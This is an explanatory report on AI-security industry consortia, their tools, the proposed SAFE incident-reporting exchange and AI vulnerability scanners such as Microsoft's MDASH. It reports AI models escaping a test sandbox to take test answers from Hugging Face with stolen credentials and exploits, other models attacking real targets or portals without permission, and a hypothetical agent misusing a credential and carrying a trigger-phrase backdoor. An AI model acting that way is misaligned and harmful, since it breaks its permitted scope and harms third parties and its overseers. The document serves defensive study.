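# Industry consortia for AI security tools and audit standards, and what they leave unchecked

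## The AI software stack and the questions an inspection can answer

Since mid-2026, groups of technology companies have been pooling open tools for checking the security of AI systems. Some tools look for flaws in software, and others inspect the packages it ships in or monitor it while it runs. The largest group is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July 2026. The Stack reported that the alliance moved on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The alliance covers the AI software stack, which is everything an AI system needs to run, from hardware drivers to the controls that limit what the system may do.

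The Open Secure AI Alliance, in *AI security has to be built in the open*, asks that every part of this stack be "open, testable, and auditable", which are three separate requirements. Anyone can read an open component. Testing it requires a copy and some skill. Auditing it also requires stated criteria and an independent person to judge the component against them, and a tool provides neither.

### One server, from the hardware up

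A hypothetical online retailer wants software to answer customers' questions and issue small refunds. A specialist firm has fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case customer-service conversations. The firm has published the fine-tuned model without the conversations or the training code. The retailer downloads it and runs it on a rented machine with GPUs, the chips that perform the model's calculations.

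There is nothing exotic about this set-up. The Canton of Basel-Stadt, in *AI Inference Software Stack*, describes a public-sector platform of five layers, from virtualised hardware to the gateways that users reach, with the open-source program vLLM among the components that serve the models. The retailer's version looks like this:

| Layer | In the example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, firmware, drivers | A rented GPU machine | Chip maker and cloud provider |
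| Host operating system | Linux | Cloud provider |
| Container image | One package holding the programs below | The retailer, building on a public image |
| Libraries | Image decoders, numerical code and much else | Many open-source projects |
| Inference server | A program of the same kind as vLLM | An open-source project |
| Weights | The fine-tuned model | The original developer, then the specialist firm |
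| Harness | Code that connects the model to orders and refunds | The retailer |
| Controls | Permissions, spending limits, logs | The retailer |

The top two rows leave out a lot of detail. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the components of machines whose hardware protects data in memory. They include platform firmware, a host operating system, the software that launches virtual machines, and a locked-down virtual machine that holds the inference server. All of these must work before the model can produce any output.

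Docker, the company that popularised container images, defines an image in *What is an image?* as a package of all the files, libraries and settings that a container needs to run. A container is a running copy of an image. Developers build an image in layers, each adding or changing files on top of the last, and nobody can alter the image after it is built. In *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) point out that an image should hold only what the application requires, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, belongs to the host machine. Inspecting every file in an image therefore does not cover the kernel. They also note that operators normally replace a container instead of repairing it, so an outdated library stays in service until someone builds and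 deploys a new image.

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. In the example, they are stored outside the image in a large file that the inference server loads when it starts. The inference server is the program that takes a request, runs it through the weights on the GPU and sends back the output.

A downloaded model can be an ordinary software risk, even though its weights are numbers and not instructions. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a flaw in vLLM before version 0.22.0. An attacker who published a malicious model on the sharing site Hugging Face could run code on a server that loaded it. The safety check relied on a Python "assert" statement, so the attack worked on servers running Python in its optimised mode, which skips those statements.

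*The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) gives the definition "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything that is not the model. Without a harness, a model can only answer and cannot act. In the retailer's case, a customer writes to ask where a parcel is. The harness adds the company's instructions and passes the message to the inference server. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness carries out the lookup with a credential (a key that opens the order database) and returns the result to the model, which then writes the reply.

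The boundary of the harness is less settled than Trivedy's equation makes it look. The blog post *Agent Harness in 2026* (2026) found no definition that all vendors follow, from NIST or anyone else. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* treats guardrails, the rules that block unwanted actions, as separate from the harness, whereas Trivedy's definition includes them. Red Hat, which sells enterprise Linux, calls an agent "a complete software stack" and lists sandboxing and data controls alongside the harness. These differences matter for certification because a claim to have reviewed "the harness" could cover very different amounts of code.

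The Open Secure AI Alliance divides the stack into seven layers: model and inference; agent and context; the harness; policy and identity; enforcement; containment and recovery; and a "trusted foundation" of hardware identity and protected keys. Together they describe a running system fairly completely, but none of them covers the training that produced the model.

### Flaws, their numbers and their scores

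A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, in *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if exploiting it does some harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program authorises organisations, many of them software suppliers, to give each vulnerability a number so that people discussing it know they mean the same one.

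The CVE Program's rules limit what can appear on the list. A number goes only to a flaw that is public or soon will be, and if nobody discloses the flaw, the organisation that assigned the number must reject the number. Flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, which excludes the retailer's own harness code. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) raises a related concern about throwaway programs that AI assistants write on demand, because no registry records their flaws. The rules also say that general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, but that a product someone has made malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, "may" count as one.

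An attack can combine flaws in different layers of the stack. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778*, an attacker could send vLLM a malformed image and get back the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers have to guess where it is, and this leak cut the guesses from about 4 billion to about 8. To run code on the server, the attacker also needed to exploit a memory error in a separate component, the JPEG2000 image decoder. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies that error as CVE-2025-9951.

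The leak was present from vLLM version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it, and its record entered the database on 2 February 2026. In January, nobody could have found the flaw in the database, even though servers running affected versions already had it.

Most records also carry a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) runs from 0 to 10, and in its current versions a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the vLLM flaw at 9.8. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database's scores have covered only a flaw's innate features, not whether attackers are using it or whether a particular company's server is exposed. When a supplier withheld all details of a flaw, the database's practice was to assign the worst-case score of 10.

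In April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, stopped trying to analyse every CVE, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the US government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. The list of critical software includes operating systems and container environments but not inference servers, though one might qualify by another route. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score and relies on the one from whoever assigned the CVE number. This is often the supplier, so suppliers now often score their own flaws without an independent check.

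The cause is the volume of published flaws, which has more than doubled since 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026 up to mid-November, 100,222 from the security vendor VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. It estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of the flaws found, a figure that Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) also reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA accordingly dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June and put exploited flaws and internet-facing machines ahead of the severity score alone. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues for much the same priorities but adds the effect on the business. For the retailer, a CVE number establishes that someone has published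 a flaw, but finding out whether an attacker could reach it on this particular server takes further work.

### Four questions

Even a perfect list of flaws would leave much of the example unexamined. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* concedes as much: securing an agent "requires more than vulnerability scanning". An inspector could be asking any of four things about the retailer's server:

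1. Does the software contain flaws?
2. What is the system doing now?
3. Is this the artifact its supplier released?
4. How was the artifact made?

"Artifact" here means any file that someone builds and hands on, such as a container image or a set of weights. People use the word "verified" for a good answer to any of the four questions, so they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Flawless software can still do the wrong thing if someone has given the agent more permissions than its job needs. A weights file can match the supplier's release exactly, but the release itself may be bad. Even a complete and honest account of how the specialist firm trained the model doesn't show whether somebody later altered the copy on the retailer's disk.

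The answers go out of date at different rates. A search for known flaws can find nothing in January and something in February even if no file on the server has changed, as any vLLM operator could have found this year. An observation of what the agent is doing is out of date almost immediately. How the model was made does not change once training is over, but the retailer was not there to observe it.

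The answer to one question can also depend on the answer to another. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, a main benefit of containers is that a team can build, test and approve the exact artifact that later goes into service. If someone swaps the file after it is tested, the test result applies only to the original file, not to the one in service.

### Five kinds of check

A scan reads files without running them and checks them against a list of known problems or suspicious patterns. A test runs the software on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Monitoring records what a system does in service, with real customers and credentials.

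An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a running machine. Its cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the statement and that nobody has changed it since. In NVIDIA's design for protected GPU machines, a program called a verifier checks signed evidence about the processor, GPU, firmware and virtual machine. It also checks a one-time number that prevents anyone from passing off old evidence as new.

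In an audit, someone independent of the party being examined checks it against stated criteria and gives an opinion that others can rely on. An auditor may use scans, tests, logs and attestations as evidence. The same scans are useful when a company runs them on itself, but they are not an audit.

### The five hidden faults

The retailer's server has five things wrong with it, all invented, and the retailer knows about none of them.

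- (a) One of the libraries in the container image has a published vulnerability with a CVE number. A repaired version exists, but nobody has rebuilt the image.
- (b) The inference server has a flaw that nobody has discovered. It has no CVE number and no score.
- (c) The agent is using a credential outside its task. The retailer issued the key so that the agent could refund the customer it was talking to, and the agent has begun using it to read other customers' payment records. The key is genuine and the database accepts it.
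- (d) Someone with access to the retailer's storage has swapped the weights file since the specialist firm released it. The replacement is an altered copy of the original, and it loads normally.
- (e) The model has a backdoor, a behaviour hidden in it during training that appears only on a chosen trigger. Someone put it there during fine-tuning, before the release: when a message contains a certain odd phrase, the model approves a refund whatever the company's policy. The altered copy in (d) still has it, and so does the original.

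Faults (a) and (b) both fall under the question about software flaws, and differ only in whether anyone has found and published the flaw yet. Fault (c) concerns what the system is doing, (d) whether the file is the one its supplier released, and (e) how the model was made. Restoring the specialist firm's original file would fix (d) but not (e). The later sections apply each kind of check to the server in turn and show which faults it finds.

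## The consortia: members, promises and governance

An industry consortium is a group of organisations, often competitors, that agree to work on a shared problem and supply the money and staff themselves. Members join by choice and can leave, and the group has no power over anyone outside it. A standards body follows a more formal process of drafts, comments and votes, after which suppliers can claim to meet the published standard and auditors can test those claims. A regulator can legally demand information and penalise companies that withhold it. In a vendor programme, one company sets the terms and chooses who takes part. An example is Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations test Anthropic's Mythos model on security work. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* lists NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike as members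 of both Glasswing and the Open Secure AI Alliance.

The Open Secure AI Alliance invites members to contribute tools, collaborate on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. Its invitation includes nothing about inspecting their products, so a buyer can easily read too much into membership. The vLLM project belongs to the alliance, but the retailer in the example cannot tell from that whether anyone has inspected vLLM.

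### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that two models escaped the sandbox and took test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, using stolen credentials and zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

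The alliance's founders drew their lesson from the clean-up, when Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the intruders had done. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports that safety filters made proprietary American models less useful for this work. An investigator's questions about an attack can look much like an attacker's. According to NVIDIA, Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

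### From 37 founders to more than 120 members

NVIDIA announced the alliance on 27 July, during a debate over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. The Trump administration was considering limits on access to Chinese models. A week before the announcement, the Linux Foundation, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others had signed an open letter against prohibiting open-weight models. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many new AI security initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate.

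Press accounts differ on how many organisations founded the alliance. SiliconANGLE reported "roughly two dozen", Infosecurity Magazine nearly 40, and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* more than 40. The best evidence is the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published on the day of the launch, which lists 37 names, including NVIDIA and the foundation itself.

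By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. NVIDIA's July launch post now names 122 "inaugural partners", but these include companies that joined after the launch. Amazon is on the list, although NVIDIA announced on 4 August that it had joined that day, so NVIDIA evidently added later members to the post. The list was still incomplete in late October. It lacked the investment firm BlackRock, which SiliconANGLE had listed as a member in August, and the software company GitLab, whose own announcement, GitLab (2026), is dated 19 October. The current total is therefore above 120, but any exact figure would be a guess.

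### The argument that defenders need open models

NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation argue that defenders need open models, but some steps in their argument have much better support than others.

They reason that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need equally capable models to detect and simulate coming attacks. The critics quoted at the launch did not dispute this, and Anthropic's Glasswing seems to be based on the same idea.

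They then argue that closed models can fail defenders at the worst moment. Their evidence is the incident at Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation even claims that Hugging Face could analyse and repair the damage "only because" it had access to open models. The case shows that a provider's filters can obstruct a legitimate investigation and that an open model was good enough for this one. But the obstacle was the provider's decision about which requests to refuse, and a provider could relax its filters for defenders it has vetted. This would only help defenders who were vetted before the attack, and a small retailer probably would not have been. The incident is therefore a good reason to keep an open model at hand, but weaker evidence that closed models cannot do the work.

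A defender who runs a model on its own hardware has more control over an investigation. No supplier can withdraw the model halfway through, and the evidence stays in-house, which matters a good deal because the logs may contain customers' data and working credentials.

The argument is weakest on the question of inspection. The Linux Foundation's post credits the success of open-source software to its "being observable" and extends the point to weights. But nobody can work out what a model does by reading its weights, as a programmer can with source code, because the numbers carry no labels. Anyone could download the retailer's model and test it, but to find fault (e) they would have to happen to enter the odd phrase that triggers the backdoor. Outsiders also can't examine the specialist firm's training data or code, only the finished model.

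Ordinary open-source code has a similar problem. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC told IT Brew that people have often contributed malicious code to open projects, and asked how anyone validates volunteers' work.

The last premise is that closed models can be misused too. NVIDIA writes that the risks "do not disappear in closed systems", which is true. Yet the Linux Foundation concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because no developer controls them after release and modified versions can be hard to trace. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 argued in Infosecurity Magazine that once a model runs in isolation, its user can modify, remove or retrain its safety controls. The provider of a closed model can at least cut off an abuser or repair a safeguard for every user at once. The Stack reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his concern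 about weaponised open-weight models as the reason for not joining and called for mandatory safety testing of all models.

The members conclude that policymakers should treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions. Their premises support keeping capable open models available to defenders, but do not settle whether a developer should release the weights of its strongest model before anyone has tested it. Most of the premises are compatible with the testing rule that Amodei wants. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells chips to people who run open models themselves.

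### What members promised and what they released

NVIDIA described the members' contributions, which range from finished programs to plans, in its posts of 27 July and 4 August. The table sorts them by the part of the stack they serve, as of August.

| Part of the stack | Released | In progress, planned or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models | NVIDIA's Nemotron and other families; Mistral's Shieldstral, which classifies unsafe content; two Cisco models that locate known flaws in code | CrowdStrike's version of a Nemotron model (in training); weights of SpaceXAI's Grok models (planned) |
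| Model files and patches | Hugging Face's Safetensors file format | IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell signed patches (terms of release unclear) |
| Harness | NVIDIA's NOOA; Amazon's Strands Agents; SpaceXAI's Grok Build | |
| Identity and permissions | SPIFFE/SPIRE, with work from HPE; Amazon's Cedar; two Palo Alto Networks tools; Red Hat's asago | Okta's reference implementations (in progress) |
| Enforcement and isolation | NVIDIA's OpenShell and NeMo Guardrails; Cisco's DefenseClaw | |
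| Search for software flaws | Tools from Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa | Microsoft's MDASH and Wiz's Atlas (terms of release unclear) |
| Tests of models and agents | NVIDIA's Garak; Microsoft's PyRIT, RAMPART and Assert; an evaluation from Cognition | |
| Monitoring | Perplexity's Numbat; parts of Uber's ADR | |
| Recovery | Veeam's Kanister | LangChain's tools for resuming interrupted work (in progress) |

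Members had released most of this by August, when the alliance was only a week old, because they brought work they already had. Each item comes from a member or an existing open project, and none is a joint product of the alliance, so an operator who wanted the whole "defense stack" would have to assemble it. Linuxiac made the same observation at the launch, calling the alliance a new initiative and not yet a complete software platform.

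Few of the contributions came with evidence of how well they work. CrowdStrike reported that its adapted model wrote correct investigation queries 96% of the time, but that figure comes from internal testing. Uber reported that its monitoring system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. These figures show that the system operates at scale, but not what share of attacks it catches.

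NVIDIA also claims more than its method supports. It catalogues "agent skills" (packaged instructions that teach an agent a task), scans them for known risks, signs them and attaches a description. It says defenders then "know exactly what an agent skill does". But a signature cannot show what a skill does, and a scan for known risks reveals only part of that.

The contributions include very little information about how anyone trained a model. NVIDIA discloses the most, publishing datasets and training techniques along with the weights of its own model families. This doesn't help the retailer, whose supplier published neither its datasets nor its training techniques.

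### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents. On 4 August it published the proposal as a request for comments, a draft that anyone may criticise or amend. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

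Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the intended participants, including companies that develop or deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure.

1. **An incident occurs.** It is reportable if an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would report certain near misses too.
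2. **The member preserves the evidence**, including prompts, the agent's traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.
3. **It warns the organisations affected** as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of data.
4. **It sends the exchange a confidential first report** within four business days.
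5. **It publishes a preliminary factual report** within 30 days, but only "when appropriate", and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
6. **It provides an update on repairs** within 90 days.
7. **The exchange looks for failures that recur** across members' reports and recommends controls. The Linux Foundation suggests that it could also publish reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to copy.

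The drafters wrote that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse a failure to report. They may have been thinking of Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

Investigators also need evidence because they cannot count on reproducing an incident afterwards, as an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this difficulty and asked for common reporting formats and better preservation of evidence. SAFE's proposal is similar.

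If the retailer joined, it would have to report fault (c), the agent reading other customers' payment records, once it noticed, because that looks like a breach of confidential information. Fault (e), the bogus refunds, fits none of the three kinds of incident that Axios lists, because the refunds happen inside the retailer's own systems, expose no data and affect nobody else's machines. TinyFish, a software company that discussed the draft in its newsletter, warns that an event may be invisible to the exchange if it leaves none of the nine categories of evidence that members would have to keep. The retailer would have little to report even about fault (c) if its harness did not log which payment records the agent opened.

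Governance is the least developed part. The Linux Foundation writes that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings, and that governance should be independent and represent all the parties. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The foundation's announcement does not settle who would sit on the governing body, who would pay for it or who would read the confidential reports. The foundation also says that enforcement is not the focus, so the "duty" to report would be at most a condition of membership.

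#### The comparison with aviation

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others in aviation confidentially report safety problems. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder". These comparisons mix two separate arrangements, since flight recorders serve the officials who investigate crashes. SAFE would combine the candour expected in a confidential report with the detailed records of a flight recorder, and so would ask companies to hand over far more than a pilot's report contains.

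Companies would report their own incidents with less protection than pilots have. TinyFish attributes the NASA system's more than one million reports to its safeguards: NASA, which does not regulate airlines, holds the data and removes identities, and people who report receive immunity from enforcement action. Axios confirms that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that volunteers damaging facts about itself. The alliance responds that security companies already share information about threats, and Julien Soriano of NVIDIA reported "very little pushback". That response is fair but incomplete, because a company that shares news of somebody else's attack takes a smaller legal risk than one that reports its own agent for breaking into a stranger's server. A private consortium cannot grant immunity, which would have to come from a legislature or a regulator.

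#### Would the deadlines make a difference?

Disclosure is currently slow. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents, collected by the security company Manifold, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the root cause in full, and only 12% named the exact model and version. SAFE's 30-day deadline for a public report would be a large improvement if companies met it, though SAFE and Manifold may not count from the same moment.

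A reporting deadline does not shorten the time an operator takes to notice a breach. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. A four-day rule would have shortened only the delay between discovery and notification.

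It would not have bound OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither is a member, even though the draft was a response to incidents that their models had caused. For this reason, Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the guidelines would be widely adopted. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said on 15 October that the company supports reporting rules through legislation or regulation, but he did not commit to a deadline and said that governments should set their own.

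Flaw reporting is a further problem that SAFE could only partly solve. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes reporting channels that are hard to find and are not connected, so a report to one developer does not speed up a report to another. A shared exchange would fix this among its members, but someone who found the same flaw in a non-member's model would have to start again.

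SAFE does not appear to be in force. The alliance's site still listed SAFE as a current request for comments after the move to the Linux Foundation in September, and neither organisation seems to have announced its adoption by December. An executive quoted by IT Brew in November still described the field as the "Wild West".

### Who runs the alliance

In July the Cloud Security Alliance, a separate industry body, criticised the new group for having no charter, board, workstreams or schedule. On 2 September, five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed responsibility for the group to the Linux Foundation, which said its governance would help vendors collaborate, as Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reported. The Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September. The group's stated aims now include helping organisations to "inspect, audit and secure" AI systems, and Techzine's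 *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* also lists shared standards and best practices.

The move resolves the concern behind the criticism, that one chip maker would control a body its competitors and customers were supposed to trust. It does not appear to have resolved the four specific complaints. In early September the alliance's site listed no charter, board or schedule for its work, and no later announcement appears to have provided them. SAFE would count as a workstream if it becomes a working group, but the alliance proposed it in August, so it did not result from the change of host.

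These gaps need not be permanent. The Linux Foundation already hosts a body without them, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) sets out OpenSSF's purpose, puts it under a governing board and opens its technical work to anyone, member or not. If the alliance had a similar document, outsiders would know who can approve a text such as SAFE and how to object to it. Without one, an auditor who wanted to rely on the alliance's guidance could not easily tell whether the alliance had agreed on it or it only reflected its drafters' views.

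### The absent laboratories and the other consortia

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent from the alliance at its launch, on 4 August and on NVIDIA's list in late October, and there is no sign that any has joined since. Meta is also missing from the list, although it signed the July letter supporting open weights. Only Anthropic's reason for not joining is on record. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, argued in Infosecurity Magazine that the major model developers "need to be at the table". He also argued that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope, but the alliance has proposed nothing on liability.

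The three companies all helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), so they do not object to consortia as such. CoSAI began in July 2024 under OASIS, a non-profit that develops open standards and software. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists 14 founders, eight of which now also belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance: Amazon, Cisco, Cohere, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Wiz. The rivals can therefore already work together on AI security in CoSAI without having to endorse open weights.

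CoSAI also started with more of the structure that the alliance lacks: a governing board, a technical steering committee and three workstreams, one of them on the risks of software and models obtained from others. Its present work includes a list of security risks and controls, with a checklist and scorecard that companies can use to assess their own AI products. Another workstream develops secure designs for agents. Any developer can take part in the technical work for free, and CoSAI relies on sponsors for money. The scorecard is closer to something an auditor could use than most of the alliance's tools because it begins to define criteria, but CoSAI intends it for self-assessment rather than audits.

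OpenSSF, by contrast, exists to secure open-source software in general, and AI is a recent addition. The alliance says it builds on OpenSSF's work and on Akrites, a Linux Foundation effort from June 2026 to coordinate repairs to critical open-source software. In May 2026 OpenSSF took in OSS-CRS, a cyber reasoning project, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* reports that on 9 November OpenSSF announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It had also joined MOSAIC, a group that tries to keep AI security guidance consistent between organisations.

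## Finding unknown flaws and getting them fixed

Checking a list of published flaws will not reveal fault (b), the undiscovered flaw in the retailer's inference server. Someone has to find it by studying or running the code.

Once the flaw is found, somebody must validate it, which means confirming that the error is real and that an attacker could exploit it. The finder then discloses it, usually in private at first, to the maintainers, the people who look after the project's code. The maintainers write and release a fix, but an attacker can still use the flaw until the retailer deploys the fix on its own server.

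Published figures often don't separate these steps. A count of flaws "found" may be mostly unchecked suspicions, and a "patched" flaw may still be open on most of the machines that run the software. For example, Anthropic keeps a dashboard of its reports to open-source projects and counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once a patch has landed after the report. "Upstream" means in the original project, from which everyone else takes copies, so the count doesn't show whether those copies have been fixed.

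### How a scanning harness works

Fuzzing, a long-established way to search for unknown flaws, feeds a program huge amounts of random data until something breaks. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* notes that OSS-Fuzz, created by Google and OpenSSF, has scanned open-source projects since 2016. A language model can instead read the code and reason about what the code should do, but it can also produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. According to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), cURL project leader Daniel Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

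Newer tools put the models inside a harness that makes them check one another's work. Microsoft has documented its own, codenamed MDASH, in unusual detail. It runs more than 100 specialised agents on several different models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes five stages:

1. **Prepare.** The system indexes the source code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get data into the program.
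2. **Scan.** "Auditor" agents read the exposed parts of the code and write up suspected flaws, with their evidence.
3. **Validate.** Other agents, the "debaters", argue for and against each suspicion. If they can't refute it, the system treats it as more credible.
4. **Dedupe.** The system merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove.** An agent builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it. For code in C or C++, a tool called AddressSanitizer can detect the moment when the program misuses memory.

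One flaw MDASH found was in the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections. The service copied a record containing the address of a block of memory, but didn't copy the block itself, so two records pointed to the same block and the code treated each as its owner. During clean-up the service released the block twice, an error that attackers know how to use to take control of a machine. An attacker could trigger it with two network packets and no password.

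The flaw involved code in six files, and an agent that read them one at a time would have missed it. The best clue was elsewhere in the same program, where a programmer had handled an identical copy correctly. Microsoft designed the auditor agents to make this kind of comparison. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026.

### What Microsoft's figures measure

All the results for MDASH come from Microsoft. In the cleanest test, the system scanned a sample driver containing 21 planted flaws, which Microsoft uses to interview security researchers. It found all 21 and raised no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. But this was a single run on one sample program, and production code is a harder target.

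Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since reported. MDASH found 96% of the 28 flaws in one component and all 7 in the other. Microsoft warns that these rates do not predict how many new flaws the system will find. It also published no false-alarm rate for the two components, which matters because a tool can find nearly every real flaw by flagging almost everything.

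The best-known figure comes from CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, on which MDASH scored 88.45% in May and 96.5% in June. CyberGym provides the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, so the benchmark tests whether the system can reproduce a flaw that someone else has already found. The June score also includes crashes caused by flaws other than the intended one.

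Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) breaks down the 52 tasks that MDASH missed in June. In 8 of them, MDASH never identified the intended flaw. In 10, it identified the flaw, but its validation stage rejected it as a false alarm. In the other 34, it could not build a working trigger, often because the program accepts only intricate file formats such as fonts or video. Most of the misses therefore came after MDASH had identified the intended flaw. Stronger models solved up to 23 of the 52 tasks.

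The ten rejected flaws also show a drawback of filtering. Debaters strict enough to spare engineers from false alarms will sometimes reject a real vulnerability, and nobody who receives the filtered list will know it had been flagged.

### Harnesses that others can use

The retailer could not run MDASH, which Microsoft offers only to a small group of customers in a private preview. If it becomes generally available, price may matter too, because code changes constantly and must be rescanned. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* claims, again based on the company's own figures, that a smaller model can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks and halve the cost.

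Three members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have released harnesses that anyone can use. NVIDIA describes Capital One's VulnHunter as a tool for "agentic AI code security". Cloudflare packages its Vulnerability Discovery Harness as a skill that people can add to their own agents. Visa's harness is meant to help fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. NVIDIA's announcement describes each in about a sentence and includes no measurements, so an operator would have little basis for choosing between them.

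Anthropic took a different approach in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), each report explains a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports before they go out.

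| Tool | Who can use it | Share of known flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH | Microsoft and selected customers | 21 of 21 planted; 96% of 28 and all of 7 past flaws | None in the planted test; no rate for the past flaws |
| OSS Scanner | Important open-source projects that apply | No figure | 1 of 97 serious findings |
| VulnHunter, Cloudflare's harness, Visa's harness | Anyone | None in NVIDIA's announcement | None in NVIDIA's announcement |

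The figures for OSS Scanner come from Anthropic, but penetration testers (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses) assessed the findings. They examined 97 that an early version had rated high or critical, across 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid. The rate of false alarms was impressively low, but these figures don't show how many flaws the scanner missed. Nobody can measure that on real code, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in it.

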